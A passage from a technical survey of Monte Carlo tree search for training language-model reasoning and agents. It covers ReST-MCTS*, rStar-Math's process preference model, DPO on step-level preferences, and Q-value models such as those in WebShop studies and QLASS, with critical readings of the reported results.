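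ReST-MCTS* uses its search to retrain the policy as well as the value model. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two other self-training methods that sample solutions without a tree. ReST-EM keeps the solutions with correct final answers, and in Self-Rewarding the model judges its own solutions. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH.

| Policy | Before training | ReST-MCTS*, round 1 | ReST-MCTS*, round 2 | ReST-EM, round 2 | Self-Rewarding, round 2 |
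|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 20.76 | 31.42 | 34.28 | 33.52 | 33.89 |
| Mistral-7B tuned on MetaMATH | 29.34 | 31.06 | 24.40 | 23.86 | 23.90 |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.18 | 24.86 | 23.90 | 25.86 | 23.86 |

The paper says that all three models improve continuously, but on MATH only LLaMA does. Most of LLaMA's first-round gain may come from learning the expected format, because it already scored 30.00 before training when its prompt included a few worked examples. Mistral rose to 31.06 and then fell to 24.40, well below where it started, and SciGLM declined in both rounds.

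The claim of continuous improvement holds for the average over three benchmarks. Mistral's average rose from 22.3 to 24.8 to 26.5, largely because its score on C-Eval Hard, a set of difficult Chinese exam questions, rose from 9.9 to 26.3. This is odd because the training used mainly mathematics questions, and the paper doesn't explain it.

Repeated training on its own solutions seems a more likely cause of Mistral's fall than errors in the value model. After one round, ReST-EM had already lowered its MATH score to 23.84 and Self-Rewarding had lowered it to 25.70, both without tree search. The data from the search may only have delayed the decline.

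### How a value model's errors can reinforce themselves

Both systems use a value model to guide the search and then train the next value model on the results. A value model's errors can therefore affect the data meant to correct them. In AlphaMath, these errors can also enter the training targets directly, because each Q includes the value head's predictions.

True rewards reduce such errors. Suppose the value head is wrong by the same amount b for every unfinished state below a certain step, and a share f of the simulations through that step end in a true reward. The error in Q is then (1 − f) × b. If training fits the targets exactly and f stays the same, each round multiplies the error by 1 − f. After three rounds, about 22 per cent of the error remains if f = 0.4, and about 73 per cent if f = 0.1. AlphaMath's three-step solutions reach answers quickly, which keeps f fairly high. In a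 tree over solutions with 50 steps, few simulations would reach an answer, and the value head would be trained mostly on its own estimates.

The correction works better for steps that the value head overrates than for those it underrates, because the search seldom returns to steps with low averages. Suppose the policy gives two steps equal probability, but the better step averages −0.8 and the other averages 0.3. If those averages didn't change, PUCT with AlphaMath's constant of 1.25 would send only 3 of 40 simulations through the better step. All 3 might stop before reaching an answer, which would leave the step's low score uncorrected.

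The labels in ReST-MCTS* contain no predictions, but they can still be wrong when the search barely explores a step. If the step is sound but the search finds no correct answer below it, r is 1 and the step's value falls. The next value model then learns to underrate similar steps.

On new questions, there are no true rewards to correct the steps that a value model overrates. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how this affects step-level beam search, using value models trained on final outcomes and PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's data. They counted a problem as solved if any of the solutions was right. Beam search beat plain sampling when each produced one solution, in one case by more than 20 points, but with 32 solutions, beam search guided by a value model fell about 20 points behind on MATH.

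Yu and colleagues traced 77 to 89 per cent of the failures with value models to steps where the program had at least one workable partial solution and discarded all of them. The problem was worst on unfamiliar questions. On the hardest MATH problems, beam search with 32 solutions trailed plain sampling by 24 points, and by 33 points when the training data had contained no problems of that difficulty. Their measure favours plain sampling, since a user without an answer key still has to pick one of the 32 solutions, but the gap shows that a flawed value model can discard a large share of correct solutions.

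Accuracy also depends on how the search divides its simulations among steps. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) repeated TS-LLM's GSM8K experiment with larger budgets. Accuracy rose from 56.0 per cent with a small budget to 56.7 with a medium one, then fell to 53.6 with a large one. In the trees that gave wrong answers, the search had concentrated on a few steps, and larger budgets made this imbalance worse.

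Their alternative, ReSCALE, chooses the next step by sequential halving. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it runs one simulation for each candidate and drops the worse half, runs two for each of the remaining four and drops the worse half again, then runs four for each of the last two. It also adds random noise to the candidates' starting scores, so that the steps the policy rates highest don't always come first. With the same kind of value model, accuracy rose with the budget, from 55.1 to 57.9 to 58.4 per cent. Ugadiarov and colleagues tested ReSCALE only for answering questions. Using it to make training labels might also help, because underrated steps would get more of the early simulations.

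### Later designs

Three members of the ReST-MCTS* team have since separated policy training from value-model training. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) first trains the policy with a variant of GRPO. It then runs tree search with the fixed policy to collect 1.1 million value targets, which it uses to train a separate value model. This avoids the instability of training both together. *ReST-RL* also drops the progress formula and uses the expected final reward as the value target.

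Zhoubian and colleagues tested the method mainly on programming, where the reward comes from running a program against test cases. On 500 problems from the APPS benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 56.5 per cent after policy training alone. Choosing the best of 260 complete programs with the value model raised this to 61.9, and tree search with the same value model reached 64.2 in about the same time, 41.5 seconds per problem. Tree search was therefore worth using when answering, unlike in AlphaMath, but ranking finished programs provided 5.4 of the 7.7 points gained. They also paired the final policy with a value model trained on the original policy. This pairing still scored 63.0 per cent, so a moderately outdated value model can remain useful.

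*Temporal-difference learning* fits a state's value partly to the model's own prediction for a later state, instead of waiting for the final result. This reduces noise but makes the estimates depend more on the model's predictions. *TDRM* (2025) trains a PRM this way and reports smoother scores from step to step and better selection of answers. The smoothing lowers high scores and raises low ones, which should limit the damage from extreme errors. A consistent error can still pass from later states to earlier ones.

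Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, compute tree values by averaging the rewards of finished solutions, without a value model's predictions. Their system, LPC-MCTS, instead addresses duplicate steps. An ordinary tree counts two wordings of the same idea as separate steps and gives each its own exploration bonus. If every inferior idea appears in five wordings, UCT eventually wastes about five times as much exploration on them.

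LPC-MCTS estimates how often similar states have come up before. Each time the search visits a state, a small added layer learns to predict a fresh string of random +1s and −1s. After n similar states, its best prediction for each entry is the average of n random signs. The mean square of that average is 1/n, so the search can estimate the count from the size of the output. With the trained policy held fixed, replacing ordinary visit counts with these estimates raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. But without a value model to score unfinished solutions, the system must generate complete solutions to get rewards, which AlphaMath's value head was meant to avoid.

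## rStar-Math: ranking steps instead of scoring them

AlphaMath trained its value head to reproduce the averages in the search tree. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, argue that these averages are too noisy to serve as scores but can still separate good steps from bad ones. Their system, built at Microsoft Research Asia, uses Q values only to pick pairs of better and worse steps. It then trains a *process preference model* (PPM), a type of PRM, to give the better step in each pair the higher score.

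Suppose a search tries two versions of step 7 in the ten-step algebra problem. The correct version has a success rate of 0.6, and the version that drops the minus sign has a success rate of 0.05. After two rollouts each, the correct step's estimate is 0 or 1 more than half the time, so it is a poor score for a step whose true rate is 0.6. But the correct step's estimate is higher than the wrong step's 79 per cent of the time, equal to it 19 per cent of the time and lower less than 2 per cent of the time.

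The table shows how often two steps with equal numbers of visits end up in the wrong order, leaving out ties.

| Visits per step | True rates 0.6 and 0.5 | True rates 0.7 and 0.3 | True rates 0.6 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 2 | 38% | 11% | 2% |
| 4 | 35% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 31% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 26% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

A couple of visits are enough to rank a sound step above a serious mistake. When both steps are decent, a quarter of the pairs are still in the wrong order even after 16 visits. The argument for ranking therefore depends on choosing pairs of steps that differ greatly in true quality.

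### Building the trees

In rStar-Math, the policy writes each step as Python code, with its reasoning in the comments. A program runs the new code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the new step if the code fails to run. This catches syntax errors and undefined variables, but not a dropped minus sign, because the code still runs.

One proof that Guan and colleagues present as a success shows how little the check can guarantee. Its argument is entirely in the comments, and the code only defines some symbols and prints the conclusion. That conclusion is that if pt + a is a perfect square for a prime p, then a^((p−1)/2) − 1 is divisible by p. This is false for p = 3, t = 2 and a = 3, since pt + a = 9 is a square but 3 − 1 = 2 is not divisible by 3.

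Each rollout adds 1 to the total q of every step on its path if its final answer is right, and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. A step's value is Q = q/N, where N is its number of visits, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as AlphaMath's values. From the third round of training, the PPM supplies a starting value for q, whose influence shrinks as visits accumulate. If a step starts at 0.9 and the next four rollouts give two right and two wrong answers, Q is 0.9/4 = 0.23. Without the starting value, it would be 0.

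rStar-Math usually runs 16 rollouts per problem, with up to eight candidates at each step, so candidates for the first step get about two visits each and deeper ones get fewer. UCT also spreads these visits unevenly. With rStar-Math's exploration constant of 2, a candidate that fails its first rollout often gets no second one if several others have succeeded. Many steps will then be labelled "bad" because of a single failure, but a step with a success rate of 0.6 fails any given rollout 40 per cent of the time.

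rStar-Math runs more rollouts on hard problems. If all 16 fail, it runs another 16. In the fourth round it ran 64 more on unsolved problems, going up to 128 where necessary. It also used 16 candidates per step and grew a second tree from a different random seed. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts and a 72 per cent chance in 128. The extra search raised the share of olympiad-level training problems with a correct solution from 62 to 81 per cent. But it was meant to find solutions, and a tree with one success among 128 rollouts still gives very rough step values.

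### From Q values to preferences

After each prefix, the program takes the two candidates with the highest Q and the two with the lowest, which makes four pairs. The high ones must lead to a right answer and the low ones to a wrong answer. Problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong produce no pairs. At the last step, candidates with the same prefix rarely give different answers, so the program compares the two correct whole solutions with the highest average Q to the two incorrect ones with the lowest.

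The PPM gives each step a score r and minimises the average, over the four pairs, of

loss = −log σ( r(better step) − r(worse step) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, σ of the difference is the probability that the first step is the better one. Scores of 0.5 and 0.1 give a probability of 0.60 and a loss of 0.51. If the scores were the other way round, the loss would be 0.91.

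Training on pairs discards the size of the difference between Q values, so a pair with values of 0.9 and −0.9 has the same effect as one with 0.2 and 0.1. Like OmegaPRM's pairwise training, it also discards the overall level of the success rates.

The PPM's score therefore can't be read as a chance of success. A tanh function keeps it between −1 and 1, so the difference between two scores never exceeds 2 and the predicted probability that one step is preferred to another never exceeds 0.88, and training keeps pushing scores towards the ends of the range. In one correct solution in the paper, the five scored steps get −0.46, 0.54, 0.9989, 0.9999 and 1.0. If the first score were a value, it would mean a 27 per cent chance of success, although that step only sets up the variables. This does no harm when the search compares candidates after the same prefix, but it matters more when rStar-Math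 adds PPM scores to the +1s and −1s in q as if they were on the same scale.

### When the extremes are real

Taking the highest and lowest of many candidates helps if their true success rates differ widely. Let τ be the standard deviation of those true rates and e the typical sampling error of an estimate. If the rates follow a Beta distribution and all candidates have the same number of visits, then on average

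real gap = observed gap × τ² / (τ² + e²)

Suppose the candidates' true success rates average 0.5, with standard deviation τ, and each candidate has two visits. One candidate succeeds twice and another fails twice, so the gap between their observed success rates is 1. If τ is 0.3, perhaps because some candidates contain serious mistakes, the true gap averages 0.53. If τ is 0.05, because the candidates are mostly rewordings of one another, it averages 0.02. With eight visits each, the true gap would average 82 per cent of any observed gap in the first case, but only 7 per cent in the second.

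A search will produce a pair whether or not the candidates differ in quality. If eight equally good candidates each have a success rate of 0.5 and get two visits, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one succeeds both times and another fails both times. Adding more candidates makes such a gap more likely, even if they are all equally good.

Selecting the steps with the highest and lowest Q also favours those with the fewest visits, and so the least evidence. A step whose only rollout happened to succeed has a Q of 1 and ranks above a step that succeeded in nine of ten rollouts, whose Q is 0.8. A minimum number of visits would reduce this problem, but Guan and colleagues don't describe one.

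### Four rounds of training

Guan and colleagues repeated the process four times on 747,000 problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a new policy from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the two correct solutions per problem with the highest average Q, then trained a PPM starting from that policy. Before training, the base model scored 58.8 per cent on MATH and solved none of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. In the "with search" columns, the PPM picks one of 8 solutions for each MATH problem and one of 16 for each AIME problem.

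| Round | Model that built the trees | Training problems solved | MATH, policy alone | MATH, with search | AIME, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 236B | 60.2% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Round 1 policy, 7B | 66.6% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | Round 2 policy and PPM | 77.9% | 75.8% | 87.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | Round 3 policy and PPM | 90.3% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 50.0% |

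The largest improvement with search came in the second round, and Guan and colleagues attribute it to more reliable Q values after they doubled the rollouts from 8 to 16. But the first round's trees came from a much larger model, so their Q values measured that model's chance of success instead of the 7-billion-parameter policy's. The change of model may have helped as much as the extra rollouts.

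Most of the later progress came from the PPM. Replacing the first PPM with the fourth, while keeping the first-round policy, raised accuracy on MATH from 75.2 to 87.0 per cent. The team stopped after the fourth round, when they checked 20 unsolved problems by hand and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them.

With 64 solutions per problem, rStar-Math reached 90.0 per cent on MATH and 53.3 per cent on AIME. These January 2025 results put a 7-billion-parameter model ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview (85.5 and 44.6) and close to o1-mini (90.0 and 56.7). The search generated about 15,700 tokens for each AIME solution, or about a million for all 64.

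Generating the training data also took a lot of computation. The first round used 80 H100 GPUs for about two weeks, and the fourth used 60 A100s for a week.

### Ranking against regression

To test the PPM, Guan and colleagues trained two other reward models on data from the fourth round: an ORM, which chose among finished solutions, and a PRM trained by regression to predict Q itself, as in AlphaMath. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the same policy throughout.

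| Reward model | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of 7 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM, no tree search | 82.6 | 26.7 | 65.0 | 64.2 |
| Regression on Q, with tree search | 88.2 | 46.7 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| PPM, with tree search | 89.4 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 75.2 |

Regression accounts for 9.3 points of the 11-point average gain over the ORM, and ranking adds the other 1.7. The comparison with the ORM changes both the reward model and how it is used, because only the step-level models guided a search. The PPM beat regression on all seven benchmarks, but by only six problems on MATH and one each on AIME and AMC, and rStar-Math reports one training run per model.

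The choice of training data may have favoured the PPM. Guan and colleagues also picked the regression model's training solutions by their high or low Q values, and such extreme values tend to exaggerate the real differences. A regression model learns these exaggerated differences, which affect a ranking model less because it learns only the order. Regression might have done better on an unselected sample of steps.

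Noise alone is also a weak argument for ranking, because random errors in Q largely cancel when a regression model learns from many examples. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses a better reason. It treats the reward for an action as f(x,a) + b(x), where b depends only on the context x, such as a problem and its prefix. If a problem is hard, b lowers the value of every candidate step. A regression model has to predict b as well as the differences between steps, whereas subtracting one candidate's value from another's removes b. *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) similarly argues that turning absolute scores into preferences removes the biases of the scale.

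Subtracting one independent estimate from another adds their variances, so the difference is noisier than either estimate alone. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, regression did better when b was zero, and learning from differences did better once b was large enough.

They also trained simple models to choose among a language model's answers to general prompts. Learning from differences was clearly better for all three sources of rewards only when each prompt had at least 64 scored answers, far more than the eight candidates per step in most rStar-Math trees. They then compared regression with rStar-Math's ranking loss in a tree search on 100 competition problems. With a linear model, ranking solved 16 problems and regression solved 15. With a small neural network, ranking solved 13 and regression solved 10. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

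### Direct preference optimisation

A PPM improves answers by guiding a search, which has to run again for each new question. Step pairs can also train the policy itself through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO needs no separate reward model. For a preferred step y⁺ and a rejected step y⁻ after the same text x, its loss is

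loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, usually the one training started from, and β controls how strongly the loss holds π to it. The formula comes from the goal of maximising a reward while staying close to π_ref. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best policy for that goal satisfies

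r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

That last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The probability ratios can then stand in for the reward.

If both steps start with a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.693. Raising the preferred step to 0.3 and lowering the other to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.640 when β is 0.1. The loss would be the same if the preferred step fell to 0.15 and the other to 0.05, because only the ratio between the two changes matters. DPO can therefore make a good step less likely, as long as the other step's probability falls by a larger factor.

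### Training the policy on tree preferences

Eight months before rStar-Math, *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used DPO on pairs from a search tree. Each pair consisted of the candidates with the highest and lowest Q at a given depth. The method updated the policy on a batch of these pairs, then built the next trees with the new policy.

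They also adjust the loss for weak evidence. If the preferred step has N⁺ visits and the rejected one N⁻, the loss treats the pair as reversed with weight α = N⁻/(N⁺ + N⁻). Visits of 6 and 2 give α = 0.25. This restores some of the information that ranking discards, because the loss is now lowest when the expression inside σ equals log(N⁺/N⁻), instead of continuing to fall as the policy's preference grows. If the preferred step has fewer visits than the rejected one, α exceeds 0.5 and training favours the step with the lower Q, so a single lucky rollout can't outweigh a well-tested alternative.

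The values in these trees combine outcomes with the policy's opinion of its own work. Each state gets

R(s) = O(s) + C(s)

where O is 1 for a right final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 before the end. C is the probability that the policy assigns to "correct" when a prompt asks whether the solution is heading in the right direction. The reward for a step is the change in R. Without discounting, the changes along a rollout add up to R at the end minus R at the start, so the opinions in between cancel. Competing steps also share the same starting state. What decides between them is the average of O + C over the finished solutions below each.

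This biases the preferences towards solutions to which the policy gives a high C. Suppose one step succeeds in three rollouts out of four, so O averages 0.5, and the policy gives its solutions an average C of 0.2. Another step succeeds in only half, so its O averages 0, but its C averages 0.9. The second step ranks higher, with a total of 0.9 against 0.7, and more rollouts would not correct the error.

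Xie and colleagues found that the policy evaluated solutions poorly without the reference answer. It gave a correct solution a higher C than an incorrect one 62.0 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 48.1 per cent on MATH; guessing would achieve 50 per cent on either. Including the reference answer in the prompt raised these rates to 74.7 and 76.6 per cent, so they included it during training. C then depends partly on the same answer key as O, which reduces the bias but also means C adds less independent information.

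### Step pairs against outcome pairs

Xie and colleagues compared training on step pairs with DPO on pairs of complete solutions, using a similar amount of compute and the same kind of feedback. They started from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and coding. Besides GSM8K and MATH, the table includes the challenge set of ARC (science exams), CSQA (common-sense questions) and SciQ (science questions not used in training). All figures are percentages.

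| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CSQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 80.8 |
| Pairs of complete solutions | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 | 87.6 |
| Step pairs, trees from the initial policy only | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 87.4 |
| Step pairs, trees from the updated policy | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 88.5 |
| Step pairs, with reference solutions in the search | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – | – |

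Step pairs beat outcome pairs by about one point on GSM8K, ARC and SciQ and trailed by 0.7 on MATH. They led by much more on CSQA, 11.7 points, but training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, did better still at 79.3 per cent. The paper's headline results for mathematics, 81.8 and 34.7, come from trees that included reference solutions, which raised the accuracy of the preference labels from 81.2 to 97.9 per cent. The version with outcome pairs didn't use reference solutions, so the extra 2.5 points on MATH can't be attributed to step-level preferences.

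Building new trees with the updated policy helped more consistently than switching from comparing outcomes to comparing steps. Xie and colleagues explain this with a theorem about training on pairs from a fixed source. If that source almost never produces a bad answer that the current policy has come to favour, training has no chance to correct that preference.

### Later use

Step-level preferences from search trees soon became a common form of training data. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) also compares the Q values of two steps that follow the same partial solution, and *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) similarly collects preferences from search trees. Other systems use such preferences to train action-value models for agents.

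*MASPRM* (2025) applies the idea to systems of several cooperating language models and selects pairs more carefully. It first removes candidates that differ only in formatting, since pairs of these would have no real difference to learn from. It then pairs up to four of the highest-valued candidates with up to four of the lowest, ignoring ties and keeping at most eight pairs per tree so that one problem doesn't dominate the data.

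The rStar series later changed direction with *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason with code through reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO.

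## Action values for agents that shop, browse and search

The preference pairs in rStar-Math came from steps of written reasoning. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used tree search to compare agents' actions, such as searches and clicks. They trained a small model, called a *Q model*, on these comparisons to help an agent choose its next action.

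Zhai and colleagues (AAAI 2025) used two tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to find a product with certain attributes below a certain price. The task ends when the agent buys something, and the reward, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the product matches the request. In HotPotQA, the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions that need facts from several passages. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The agent can take up to 10 actions in WebShop and 7 in HotPotQA.

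### Building the trees

The search uses rollouts and has no value model. UCT, with the usual constant of √2, picks a path down the tree. At the end of the path, the agent samples five actions, and the environment carries out each one and returns an observation. The agent then continues from the new states until it finishes the task or reaches the depth limit. Finished attempts get their true reward, and those that reach the limit get a fixed negative reward.

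The backup updates every state on the path with the usual running average, V(s) ← V(s) + (r − V(s))/N(s). (The published equation has an indexing error and uses the old average from the preceding state.) As in written reasoning, an action's value is the average stored in the state it leads to, provided the environment always responds to that action in the same way.

The search runs for up to 30 iterations but stops early if an attempt earns the full reward of 1. Stopping at the first success saves rollouts but biases the average values of the actions leading to it upwards. Early stopping has a larger effect in HotPotQA, because a tree that stops at the first right answer contains hardly any other successes. Every action off the successful path has then led only to failures, whether its true success rate is 0 or 60 per cent. The estimated values of these actions differ only according to how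 often their attempts ran out of steps, because a wrong answer scores 0 and running out of steps scores less than 0.

### From the tree to a Q model

To make training pairs, the program finds the finished attempt with the highest reward and follows it back to the root. At each state on this path, the attempt's action is the "win" action and the candidate with the lowest Q is the "lose" action. Zhai and colleagues use pairs because rough values are still good enough to rank actions, which is also why Guan and colleagues later used them in rStar-Math.

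The win action doesn't always have the highest Q. Suppose one action led to rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and another from the same state led to 0.7 three times. The first is the win action because the best attempt passed through it, although its average reward is 0.33 and the other's is 0.7. If these were the only two candidates, training would favour the action with the lower average.

The Q model is Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which Zhai and colleagues trained on the pairs with the DPO loss. Its score for an action is

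Q(s,a) = β × [ log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) ]

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model and β is 0.1. (The published formula puts the lose action in the second term and leaves out its logarithm, but the same action belongs in both terms.) If training raised an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, its score is 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11. If training lowered another action's probability from 0.4 to 0.2, its score is −0.07. The Q model then prefers the first action, even though the second started out four times as likely. Like the scores of rStar-Math's PPM, these numbers can rank actions from the same state, but they aren't expected rewards.

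On a new task, the agent samples five actions at each step, the Q model scores them, and the agent performs only the one with the highest score. The agent therefore needs no search tree and never has to undo an action, but it generates about five times as much text as an agent that samples one action per step.

### Results with five candidates

The training data for all the results below came from Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The table gives the average reward on 100 test tasks of each kind.

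| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with Q model | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with Q model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The Q model doubled Phi-3-mini's reward on WebShop. Fine-tuning Phi-3-mini itself on data from the same kind of search helped less. The best of three fine-tuning methods was ETO, which applies DPO to pairs of complete attempts. It reached 0.53 on WebShop and 0.27 on HotPotQA.

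A stronger baseline is best-of-five sampling, in which the agent makes five complete attempts and keeps the one with the highest true reward. It scored 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotPotQA, even though it uses information that the Q model doesn't have. Choosing at every step can beat choosing among finished attempts because it stops mistakes from accumulating. Suppose a task needs five correct choices and the agent gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. A single attempt succeeds 17 per cent of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A perfect Q model that chose from five candidates at every step would succeed 99 per cent of the time.

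With 100 test tasks, each HotPotQA score has a standard error of about 0.05. The difference between 0.35 and 0.34 is one question, too small to be meaningful. The improvement from 0.20 to 0.35 is more convincing because it is over two standard errors of the difference. GPT-4-turbo's gains of 0.06 are smaller than one standard error of the difference. The other agents improved in all six comparisons, so the Q model probably transfers, but its benefit to a strong agent could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

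Zhai and colleagues also trained a Q model on pairs of complete attempts instead of pairs of actions. With five candidate actions per step, Phi-3-mini scored 0.50 on WebShop using this model and 0.61 using the step-level model, which was trained on pairs of actions. The step-level model also scored higher with three candidates (0.50 to 0.42) and seven (0.63 to 0.51). These results support labelling individual actions, but they don't show that the labels have to come from tree search, because Zhai and colleagues didn't test labels from independent rollouts.

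On pairs held out from training, the step-level model preferred the win action 83 per cent of the time in WebShop and 67 per cent in HotPotQA, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower figure to HotPotQA's binary reward and the early stop. Noisy labels also limit the score. If 20 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order, a perfect judge would agree with the tree only 80 per cent of the time. The paper gives conflicting results for actions sampled by Llama-3.1-8B, with one passage reporting a slight drop in accuracy and another reporting higher accuracy than on Phi-3-mini's actions.

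On HotPotQA, fewer than 400 training pairs from about 250 questions were enough for the method to produce a clear improvement. Zhai and colleagues also varied the number of search iterations and counted the successful attempts and training pairs. Both counts rose until nearly every search had ended, which happened before the 50th iteration. But they did not measure how accurate the values were, so this experiment can't show whether longer searches gave better labels or only more of them.

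### QLASS: backing up the best result

In Zhai and colleagues' trees, the stored values are averages, but the win action comes from the single best attempt. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, use the best result throughout. They first fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert demonstrations and let it explore each training task. Once the tree is complete, the program works from the leaves to the root with a version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the values of the actions that can follow it:

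Q(s,a) = r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)

The maximum is over the next actions a′ in the tree, and the discount γ is 0.9. If the last action of an attempt earns a reward of 1, the action before it gets a value of at least 0.9 and the one before that at least 0.81. Opening actions therefore get higher values in shorter attempts than in longer ones that earn the same reward.

Scoring each action is useful because agents often waste steps. In one household task, the fine-tuned agent cooled a lettuce and put it on the counter as instructed, then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. QNet, the value model trained on the search trees, scored closing the fridge at just 0.10, and the agent it guided stopped when the task was done.

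QLASS doesn't use UCT. To limit computation, it starts new branches only from the early part of an attempt, up to a depth of 3 in WebShop, 6 in SciWorld (science experiments described in text) and 8 in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). If a new branch earns no reward, QLASS doesn't explore further from the states on it. As in OmegaPRM, a sound action can therefore be wrongly given a value of 0. For example, an action that succeeds 40 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing on its first attempt, and if it does, it normally keeps a value of 0.

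Lin and colleagues then rescale the values in each tree so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and train QNet to predict the rescaled values. This removes differences between tasks, so if the best purchase in one tree received a reward of 0.3 and the best in another received 1, both final actions get a value of 1. QNet can still compare actions within a task, but its scores no longer estimate the reward.

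The table compares QLASS with the fine-tuned agent, ETO, and best-of-six sampling, which keeps the attempt with the highest true reward. SciWorld and ALFWorld results are for tasks unlike those in training, and all figures are average rewards multiplied by 100.

| Method | WebShop | SciWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of six attempts | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
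| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

QLASS solved 18 more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks than best-of-six did. On WebShop, it scored 70.3 with about 240,000 tokens per task, while best-of-N sampling scored 68.4 with 400,000.

The published test procedure for QLASS also generates a number of attempts and keeps the one with the highest true reward. The comparison with best-of-six is still fair, since both methods have the same budget and use the true reward to choose an attempt. The comparison with ETO may be unfair, because Lin and colleagues state the number of attempts only for self-training, where it is one. If the main tests used more, part of QLASS's lead over ETO comes from choosing attempts by their true reward.

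### When the average and the maximum disagree

Suppose a shopping agent can open one of two product pages, and the search tree contains four next actions from each. All four actions from page A lead to a purchase with a reward of 0.6. From page B, one action leads to a purchase with a reward of 1, and the other three lead to a reward of 0.

| Backup | Page A | Page B | Preferred page |
|---|---|---|---|
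| Average | 0.60 | 0.25 | A |
| Maximum, with γ = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.90 | B |

Which page is better depends on how the agent will act afterwards. Page A is better if the agent picks its next action at random from the four, but page B is better if a Q model lets it pick the right action there more than 60 per cent of the time. The average is closer to the policy value, while the maximum is closer to the best reachable value.

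The maximum is less reliable when the environment is random. Suppose a payment button works a quarter of the time because the site is faulty, and the agent tries it in four separate branches. There is a 68 per cent chance that at least one branch succeeds, which makes the maximum 1, although no later choice can raise the chance of success above 25 per cent. A full Bellman equation averages over the environment's responses to the same action and takes the maximum only over different actions. A tree that tries each action once has only one response per action, so it cannot distinguish a good action from a lucky response.

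The maximum can work far better than the average for finding a solution during a search. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026) compared the two in *Agent Alpha* on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, with GPT-5-mini as the underlying model. Their agent solved 64.3 per cent of the 361 tasks with the maximum and 45.4 per cent with the average. With the average, it did worse than Agent S3, a rival that solved 54.3 per cent by making three complete attempts and selecting one. The search only has to find one successful path, and Tang and colleagues argue that averaging obscures such a path by mixing in the results of failed paths nearby.

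This doesn't settle which backup makes better training labels. A label that estimates the policy's own chance of success should count the failures. The values in Agent Alpha also come from a multimodal model that scores the results of several candidate actions side by side, and averaging those scores along a path is different from averaging final rewards. When the model scored each action separately, the success rate fell from 64.3 to 58.0 per cent.

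Lin and colleagues compared the backups as a source of training data. They used values from the same trees to guide the agent, then trained it further on the attempts it produced. Backing up the maximum value produced the best agent. Backing up the average worked only slightly better than giving every action in an attempt the final reward.

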